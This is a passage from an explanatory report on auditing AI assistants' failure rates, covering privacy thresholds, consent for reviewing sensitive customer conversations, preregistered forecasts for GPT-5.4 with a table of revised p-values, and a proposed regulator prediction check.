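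Many organisations protect people in small groups by withholding any count below a threshold such as ten, but this can distort aggregate reports. In the model report, the rule would hide the six unflagged failures, which account for 45% of the estimated total. The company could instead publish the weighted total and let an auditor see those six failures.

Outsiders can use donated conversations to do their own testing, but the results are less accurate, as the weaker forecasts from WildChat showed. Auditors inside the company can use the better data and check individual labels. They should also see how many conversations each privacy rule removed, because otherwise they cannot tell how much of the traffic the sample represents.

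#### Whether to use sensitive conversations at all

The passenger who described a miscarriage was asking for a refund and did not expect the message to become a test item. Accepting long terms of service is weak evidence that a person agreed to that use. Gebru and colleagues therefore ask dataset creators to reproduce the exact wording of any notice and consent, and to say whether people can later withdraw their consent. If passengers learn that staff read such messages, some will stop explaining why they need help, and the log will lose the messages that review was meant to keep.

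However, bad answers can hurt these passengers more than most. A company that never examines their conversations will hear only from those who complain, and someone too embarrassed to share a conversation may also be too embarrassed to complain about it. If the company already stores the messages, declining to review them protects people only from having them read, since the messages remain stored.

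Whether review is acceptable depends largely on whether people would agree to it if asked plainly, and on whether the results would be used to help them. The company can ask them, and if some refuse, it can still publish an honest report by limiting its prevalence figures to those who agreed and testing sensitive situations with scenarios that counsellors or station staff write. These scenarios stress-test the assistant but can't be used to estimate how often it fails in those situations.

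### Recording forecasts before release

A company that forecasts its failure rate should record the forecast before release and publish the measured rate beside it afterwards. In the model report, the forecast of 0.40% was too low by a factor of about 1.4. Without a dated record, the company could track 20 kinds of failure and publish only the forecasts that came out well, or measure the rate in an unusually quiet week. The record should therefore specify the forecasts, the definition of each failure, the grading instructions, the measurement dates and the scoring method.

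Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on OSF, a public site for research records, on 6 March 2026, and committed to measuring failures from 7 to 21 days after release. They filed the revised forecasts on 20 April and report that nobody on the team saw the outcomes until the next day.

They then found two mistakes. One had weakened the stress-test estimates they were trying to beat. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. Correcting both made replay look less impressive. The table gives the probability (p) of a result at least this favourable to replay if replay were no better than the alternative.

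| Version of the analysis | Replay against "no change" | Replay against the converted stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, revised forecasts | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Someone who saw only the April result would have thought replay was clearly better than the stress test. The team published every version, so readers can see how much the answer depends on revisions. They still have to rely on the team's account of when it first looked at the outcomes, because GPT-5.4 was already in public use when the revised forecasts were filed.

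An auditor inside the company could remove most of that doubt by holding the forecasts, drawing the sample after release, running the fixed grading instructions and having people relabel some of the results. Outsiders without access could replay public conversations to see whether the company's figures are plausible, but could not confirm them.

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) proposes another check that needs no private logs. A regulator would write new tests, describe them to the developer without letting it run them, and ask it to predict the results. If the predictions were little better than chance, the regulator could demand more testing or delay the release. This would measure how well the developer understands its model, but a developer that can predict the results of a regulator's tests may not be able to predict how the model responds to what customers type.

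Chan is unsure that the exercise is worthwhile, because a wider range of tests might provide the same reassurance more simply. Incentives are also a problem. If a regulator punishes only forecasts that are too low, a developer can protect itself by always forecasting a high failure rate. Scoring forecasts by their multiplicative error avoids this, because it treats overestimates and underestimates alike.
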